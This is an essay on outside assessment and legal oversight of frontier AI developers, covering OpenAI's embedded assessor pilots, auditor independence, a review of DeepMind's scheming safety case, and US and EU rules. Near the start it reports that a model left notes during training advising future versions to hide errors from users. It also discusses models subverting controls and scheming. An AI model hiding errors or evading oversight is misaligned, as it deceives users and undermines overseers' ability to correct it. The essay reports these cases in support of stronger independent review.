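Apollo Research has the broadest task. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out four questions: whether training rewards models for subverting controls, whether tests can provoke them into doing it, whether they have done it while OpenAI's staff were using them, and whether the company could detect the reasoning behind it. The concern has some basis. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, during its training, left notes advising future versions to hide errors from users.

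In one assessment, METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but only within a single training run. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on METR and OpenAI agreeing on what it will cover.

Goodfire looks more like a contractor. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI calls its own researchers the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work, though Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Its work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it does less to help outsiders judge whether to trust OpenAI's decisions.

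### What the assessors may hear and publish

Apollo may speak only to employees OpenAI has authorised, although it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*.

If an authorised engineer tells Apollo that a model's monitoring was switched off for a week, Apollo can't publish this on the engineer's word alone. It can ask OpenAI to confirm the claim formally (an "attestation" in the agreement) or look for independent proof, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines and Apollo finds no proof, Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to confirm something and how this limits its conclusions, but readers wouldn't learn what the engineer had claimed.

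There is a reasonable case for this rule, because an engineer can be mistaken and a published rumour is hard to correct. But an employee who is not on the list can't discuss a serious concern with Apollo without OpenAI knowing. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, so many employees would probably keep quiet.

OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property. It can also ask Apollo to remove confidential details from its two public reports, even if those details are the evidence for a conclusion. OpenAI has agreed not to do either merely because a finding is unfavourable. That promise is valuable but hard to check, because an embarrassing fact about how a company trains its models is often also a trade secret. Apollo's best protection is its right to explain publicly how the restrictions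 affected its work.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of these agreements. Transluce keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This omission is serious because the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing, and a report limited to released models could miss a similar danger.

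Transluce will give its complete findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) and can take disputes about access or redactions to the committee. This gives the committee a source of information other than the company's managers, which could improve its decisions even if the public sees only part of the report.

OpenAI had earlier said that developers should have time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. This is normal and sensible for a security flaw, since publishing it early would help attackers. But for a release decision, the delay means customers may use a faulty model for weeks before they learn that an assessor had found the fault.

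### The promise of employee-like access

In September 2026, after Anthropic pledged to give embedded evaluators employee-level access, Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None of them can read Slack, the messaging service where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She wants assessors to interview employees, who can tell them what the assessors have overlooked.

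Two of the researchers whom OpenAI dismissed made similar complaints. Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. According to Mowshowitz, Mikita Balesni said that before he left, he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and had asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they also saw how it dealt with outside evaluators.

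Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors investigate and has given each of them different terms. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. A spokesperson said assessors could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work with outside assessors, said the assessors were getting deep access to the sensitive tools and models that matter most for checking its current safety claims.

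Much of this reply is reasonable. A six-week pilot is a sensible way to discover problems before letting outsiders see more, and an assessor who studies deception doesn't need to read the marketing department's messages. But Altman had promised employee-like access, and a lack of industry standards doesn't explain why OpenAI offered less. In October, METR had suggested a more practical standard, under which assessors would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's assignment is narrower than the survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed.

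More importantly, Mowshowitz points out that none of the four assessors is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Constantin reports that OpenAI's September document had called for assessors to make a similar check, on whether staff had followed the conditions in a safety case. (A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the company is managing the risks of an activity adequately.) Such a check could have helped settle whether OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required.

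In December, Nightingale researchers said the limits on access could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo's report would still be informative if it read "we found no subversion in the records we saw, and OpenAI withheld these records", provided that readers didn't shorten it to "Apollo found no subversion".

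More access helps only if assessors have time to use it. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days at OpenAI. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as less reliable than human researchers. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

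#### How Anthropic's arrangements compare

Anthropic made the employee-level pledge first, without a rival promising to match it. Under its earlier arrangements for outside review, the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust approve the people who review its Risk Reports. OpenAI itself chose the four organisations, and it must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, though Transluce says this lets OpenAI screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

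A reviewer who needs the trustees' approval has less reason to please Anthropic's managers. But OpenAI's assessors may see evidence that a finished report would leave out. Neither company lets its outside reviewers stop a release.

### What a full audit would cover

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits much broader than OpenAI's pilots. An auditor would check whether a developer's safety and security claims are true, and whether it follows its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audit would cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

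An outside auditor would examine the whole company, because a model can pass every test while the company remains unsafe. For example, the version sold to customers might refuse to help with cyberattacks, while employees use a version without those safeguards on a poorly protected network. A test of the public model would miss this, so the auditor would also look at computer security, internal use and how the company makes safety decisions.

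The paper describes four levels of assurance, which tell readers how much confidence an audit can support:

1. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about a particular system. The paper treats this as the best of current practice and recommends it for all developers of the most capable models.
2. The second level involves more non-public information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider look at its risks. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
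3. At the third, the auditor takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and procedures, but nobody can yet do this in practice.
4. The fourth, also not yet feasible, would let an auditor rule out any significant deception by the company.

OpenAI's pilots probably fall between the first two levels. The assessors see internal models and training records that outsiders rarely see, but OpenAI still selects much of the evidence, and nobody has been asked to examine the company as a whole.

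Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to expire when the facts behind them change, because a company can retrain a model or remove a filter the day after the auditor leaves. They propose combining occasional deep reviews, extra reviews after major releases or incidents, and automatic monitoring in between. This would suit AI developers better than an annual report, but it would require far more trained auditors than exist today.

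### The auditors' own conflicts

An outside assessor can have conflicts of interest too. Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, including any with the companies they audit. Standard terms of engagement would make it harder for a developer to shop around for a lenient auditor. People who move between developers and auditors would have to wait before starting the new role. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

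OpenAI's protocols have a section on conflict disclosures and waiting periods, so the company recognises the problem. OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz relays, and Goodfire turned the idea down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it assesses has far more at stake than an ordinary fee. A waiting period for individual employees would not address this conflict.

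Past collaboration can also create a conflict of interest. Apollo has worked with OpenAI to stress-test the company's methods for preventing scheming. That experience makes Apollo better qualified for its new task, but it may make its researchers slower to doubt methods they helped to test. To address this, a developer could ask another assessor to repeat the most important checks.

Disclosure would probably be the weakest of these rules, since advisers in the coin-jar experiments gave worse advice after disclosing their conflicts. Changing who pays has better support, because it was part of the package that worked in Gujarat. Transluce is taking no payment for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Forgoing payment removes the direct financial incentive, but Transluce still needs OpenAI's cooperation for the larger assessment they plan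 for early 2027. An assessor who wants to keep its access may soften a report, much as one who wants another fee might.

The paper's own contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which could all gain work if auditing becomes normal. Their case for auditing may still be right, but it comes partly from potential auditors. (The paper says that contributing to it does not mean endorsing every claim.)

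The paper also recommends a body that would supervise the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. It would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects accounting firms in the United States. Like Gujarat's second measuring team, the body could repeat a sample of each auditor's tests. An auditor who expected this would have a reason to be careful even when the developer wanted a quick approval.

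### Reviewing Google DeepMind's argument from outside

Assessors can also do useful work from outside the company if the developer publishes its reasoning. Google DeepMind argued in a published safety case that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both great skill at acting covertly and an adequate understanding of its own situation to cause such harm. Tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these.

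*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports six outside reviewers' assessment of the safety case. Each spent about a day a week on the review for three months. They worked from published documents, and Google DeepMind's only involvement was to clarify its main claim beforehand and comment on a draft at the end.

The reviewers praised the safety case as unusually clear and commended Google DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they found that important information was missing. The safety case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or at least 100 deaths from a single incident. It did not make clear whether the argument covered the model alone or also the tools attached to it, which employees would use the model and for what, or how long the conclusion would remain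 valid as models improved. The reviewers also could not tell whether the company had used the safety case when it decided to deploy the model.

The reviewers also found little evidence for the first step of the argument, Google DeepMind's assumption that ordinary supervision stops people from causing severe harm unless they are exceptionally good at hiding what they do. Their counterexample was a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million computers in 2024, without anyone hiding anything. The safety case therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its wording suggests, though this does not show that Gemini was dangerous.

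The reviewers recommend that a developer state which decision its safety case supports, define the harm the case rules out, and describe the system, its users and the period for which the conclusion holds. The developer should also share its analysis of how harm could occur. Reviewers should do their own analysis before comparing the two, since someone who starts with the developer's list of dangers may overlook whatever the developer missed.

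The team's work supports outside review in general, because part-time reviewers found substantial problems in one of the better published safety cases. It also shows what embedding reviewers could add. Google DeepMind may have had internal documents that answered some of the questions, but reviewers without access to them couldn't know whether the company had skipped the analysis or just not published it. The review also came too late to affect the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro the year before.

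### Does outside review raise public trust?

The polls on AI companies showed that most Americans like the idea of independent testing. But nobody seems to have run an experiment comparing people's trust in a release after an outside review with their trust after an internal one.

The result is hard to predict from other fields. The Gujarat trial measured whether auditors reported truthfully, not whether people living near the plants believed them. Wall Street investors may have responded more to the banks' names than to the quality of their research. If people judge AI assessors by reputation too, a famous assessor with little access might reassure them more than an obscure one with full access.

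An honest assessor will also sometimes lower trust, and should. If an assessor examines ten models and finds serious faults in two, trust should fall in those two and rise in the other eight. A company that wants assessors only to reassure people would see the two bad reports as a failure of the programme and might choose different assessors next time.

Journalists and researchers who first reacted to OpenAI's programme read the terms closely and discounted it because of the limits they found. Their reactions are only limited evidence, because they follow the industry much more closely than most people do. The wider public may notice only that outsiders checked the model, in which case a weak review could gain as much public trust as a strong one.

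### Who chooses, who pays, who publishes and who can stop a release

The trial in Gujarat helps to show which of these features matter most.

| Feature | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor | The plant | Chance | OpenAI |
| Who pays | The plant | A central pool | Nobody pays Transluce a fee, but OpenAI covers its computing costs |
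| Who receives the findings | The regulator | The regulator | The SSC gets Transluce's full report, and the public gets a version OpenAI can redact |
| Who can act on a bad finding | The regulator | The regulator | The SSC, which can halt a release |

Under both systems, the regulator received the auditors' reports and could punish violators. Under the old system, this power achieved little because the reports were so often false. A power to stop releases would be similarly weak if the assessor had reasons to reassure whoever held it. The assessor therefore needs to be chosen and paid independently before such a power can achieve much.

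Truthful reports alone would not have been enough either. The plants probably cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to act on what the auditors found. OpenAI's assessors have no comparable power, and their schedules are not tied to launches. OpenAI could use an important test to justify a release in December, and Transluce could discover in January that the test doesn't work. OpenAI could prevent this by agreeing not to release a model until the SSC has received the assessors' findings on it and answered them in writing.

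Control over publication affects outsiders' trust more directly than it affects the quality of the decision. The SSC can act on a secret report, but the public can't tell whether it did. Since some secrecy is necessary, a fair compromise would let the assessor publish its overall conclusion without the company's approval and let someone other than the company settle disputes about which evidence to leave out.

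OpenAI could make its assessors more independent without waiting for a new industry body. The SSC could choose them and have the OpenAI Foundation pay them. This would take both decisions away from the managers who want to launch, although neither the Foundation nor the committee is fully independent of the company. A fund supported by all the large developers, with a separate body to assign the assessors, would come closer to the system that worked in Gujarat. Few organisations are qualified, so the assignments could hardly be random, but a developer could no longer drop an assessor for reporting bad news.

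## Which of these separations are required, and by whom?

Neither the European Union nor any of the three US states with laws on the most advanced AI models requires people who would profit from a release to step aside from the decision. The strictest American rule is an Illinois law that will make large developers hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. In September 2026, six companies also promised the White House that they would set up internal checks, outside audits and independent board committees, but nobody can enforce that promise. (OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general bind only OpenAI.)

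### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Nvidia (Jensen Huang), along with Elon Musk for xAI and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They agreed to four layers of checks:

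1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and after release.
2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

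The accord's second layer resembles internal audit, which OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lacks. But the accord doesn't say whom the team should report to, so a team under the head of research would satisfy it. The board committee must make sure problems are fixed, but the accord doesn't explicitly give it the power to stop a release.

None of the four commitments defines "independent", so an auditor whom the company chooses and pays could qualify. For directors, companies often use the definition in stock exchange rules, which allows a director to be independent of management while owning a lot of shares. A committee of such directors could oppose the chief executive and still profit from launches. OpenAI could probably present its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) as the independent committee without changing it, although most of the committee's members appear to sit on the company's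 board.

The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a testing method, according to Business Standard. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that the four layers would give customers and the public confidence in the technology, as Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reports. Zuckerberg made the same claim in a post quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), but neither he nor the signatories cited evidence for it.

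### Annual audits in Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that train the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of these developers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

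Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each of these companies to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a single incident of certain kinds, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when it decides whether to release a model, but the law doesn't specify who should make that decision.

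Each year, the company must hire an auditor to check whether it has met these duties. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. The company can pay the auditor, but the payment may not depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, but the company may require her to read them on its premises and may restrict her notes. Her report covers any serious breaches, the company's internal controls, the authority of the senior staff who run them, and the audit team's conflicts of interest. The company then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

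This would fill a gap in OpenAI's embedded assessments, since none of the four assessors checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. An auditor who reports a serious breach would keep this year's fee but could lose next year's contract, as Gujarat's pollution auditors could under the old system. Illinois also has no second team to repeat a sample of the auditors' checks.

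Suppose a developer's framework requires the head of safety to approve every release, and in March 2028 the chief executive releases a model over her objection. The auditor should find and report this, and the state's attorney general could then seek a penalty of up to $1 million. By then, customers might have been using the model for most of a year. If the framework had never required her approval, the auditor would have no breach to report.

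The Illinois law also protects staff who work on serious safety risks if they report a danger or a violation. They can report anonymously inside the company, which must update them every month on its investigation. Officers and directors see these reports at least once a quarter, but the company can withhold a report from anyone accused in it. This exception is the closest the law comes to recusal, though a director who is kept from reading a complaint can still vote to release the model it concerns.

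From 2027, Illinois will require privately held developers to tell the state who owns 5% or more of them. For publicly traded developers, the threshold is 50%. These disclosures will reveal very little about the people who approve releases, because a reviewer could own shares worth millions of dollars and still hold far less than 5%.

### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted text, contains almost the same framework duty as the Illinois law. A developer must describe the "internal governance practices" that put its framework into effect, but can choose those practices itself. It must also disclose how much outside evaluators helped assess a model, but it doesn't have to use any. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*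 (2025) notes that the state's governor vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

In September 2026, California passed two more laws, both about auditors. SB 813 requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations". According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the agency must consider whether an auditor manages its conflicts of interest and is free from control by the company it assesses. Auditors may charge market rates, but their pay can't depend on their conclusions. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, CIO Dive reports.

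SB 813 explicitly does not require developers to undergo an audit. They may want one anyway, because a court can take the audit into account if someone sues over harm caused by a model. A developer could also hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, which would make it harder to accuse the company of seeking out a lenient auditor.

New York's RAISE Act, which also takes effect in January 2027, closely resembles the other two state laws. WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires one independent audit when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. But *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, finds no equivalent of the Illinois audit in New York or California. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand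 as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also treats the audit as an Illinois addition, so New York probably does not require one.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. It leaves the division of this work largely to a code of practice published in 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

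The code calls for signatories to give different people responsibility for managing risks, monitoring them, overseeing the process and checking that it works. A board committee or similar body handles oversight, and internal audit typically does the checking. The code also calls for independent outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Staff who assess risks should have incentives and enough independence to judge them without bias. This goes further on pay and reporting lines than the American laws do, but it doesn't stop those staff from owning shares.

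| Rule | Internal roles | Board oversight | Outside review | Auditor's independence | Protection for staff who report problems | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | A team to check the controls | Independent committee | Auditor or evaluator | Promised but undefined | None | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer decides, auditor assesses | No committee required | Annual audit from 2028 | No financial interest, and no pay tied to the result | Yes | $1 million, then $3 million |
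| California SB 53 | Developer decides | No committee required | Developer discloses any it used | No rule | Yes | $1 million |
| California SB 813 | None | None | Voluntary | Criteria due by 2028, with a registry under AB 1405 | None | Auditor can lose its designation |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer decides | No committee required | Probably none required | No rule | General state employment law | $1 million, then $3 million |
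| EU AI Act and code | Code separates four roles | Code asks for a committee or similar body | Code asks for it, with exceptions | Code asks for it | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

None of these rules requires recusal or bars people with a financial stake from signing off on safety. Any limits on financial interests apply only to auditors. Illinois, for example, prohibits an audit firm from having a financial interest in the developer but doesn't limit how many shares the executive who approves the release can own.

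A developer could still make recusal binding on itself by writing it into its framework, because California and Illinois can penalise a company for breaking its own framework. The rule would be enforceable at least for releases that involve catastrophic risks. The company could later delete the rule, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.

The American penalties are small for companies of this size. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million, enough to matter when executives weigh the cost of delaying a launch.

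### Evidence of compliance so far

Little evidence exists yet of how well these rules work, mainly because so few have taken effect. SB 53 has the longest record of the American laws. In one public test of it, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI denies this. California's first anonymised report on safety incidents is due in January 2027, and the Illinois equivalent two years later. The European Commission's power to fine developers of general-purpose models was due to start only in August 2026.

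The accord doesn't require companies to report their progress, so outsiders depend on what the companies announce. OpenAI's embedded assessors arrived seven weeks after the signing and fit the third layer fairly well. But Sam Altman had already promised earlier in September to admit such assessors, so little of the credit for them belongs to the accord.

Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that state attorneys general, federal regulators and congressional committees are investigating alleged harms from AI more aggressively. These investigations may eventually reveal how companies approved particular releases, but many concern harm that has already happened, and a company can have a poor approval process for years before anyone is hurt.

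### Should the law require separation?

The best argument for a legal duty is that a company can't quietly drop it when it becomes expensive. OpenAI promised outside assessors the kind of access employees have but gave them much less, and they had no legal right to the rest. On Wall Street, biased research fell most at the banks that authorities had punished and placed under the strictest terms. A law also applies to competitors, so a developer that delays a launch to satisfy an auditor needn't worry that its rivals skipped the audit.

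Under the voluntary accord, competing companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, which Crowell & Moring warns may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. If a legislature set the standards, the companies wouldn't have to agree on them among themselves.

Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, and OpenAI has endorsed the three states' shared approach as the basis for a national standard, according to MultiState. Their support suggests that these laws are workable, but it may also mean that the laws require little the companies weren't already doing.

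TechNet, an industry group, objected to the Illinois audit because it would require private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection is fair, because the auditor has to decide whether a company "substantially complied" with its duties, and the profession has no settled standard for auditing AI safety. Many auditors will probably concentrate on what they can easily verify, such as whether a report exists and who signed it, so a company with a weak framework could pass every year.

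The penalty for breaking a framework could make this worse. A company can break a promise to block 99% of dangerous requests but will almost never break one to use "appropriate safeguards", so lawyers will tend to recommend the vaguer wording. Outsiders would then lose some of the detail that companies now publish voluntarily.

A voluntary pledge can also take effect sooner than a law. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the Illinois Senate passed the bill on 21 May and the House passed it on 27 May, by 110 votes to none. But the bill's audits don't begin until 15 months after the companies signed the accord, and a developer could appoint an auditor and a board committee well before then. The accord sets no penalty for a developer that does neither.

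Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which contains many of the accord's principles, including outside evaluation. Illinois will let developers follow a federal law instead of its own only if the federal law requires equivalent audits. A federal law with weaker audit requirements would therefore leave the Illinois audits in place, unless Congress overrides state law.

Lawmakers could avoid much of TechNet's objection by regulating who approves a release. Competent auditors may disagree about whether a model is safe enough, but they should be able to agree on who signed the approval and whether that person owned shares or had a bonus that depended on the launch date.
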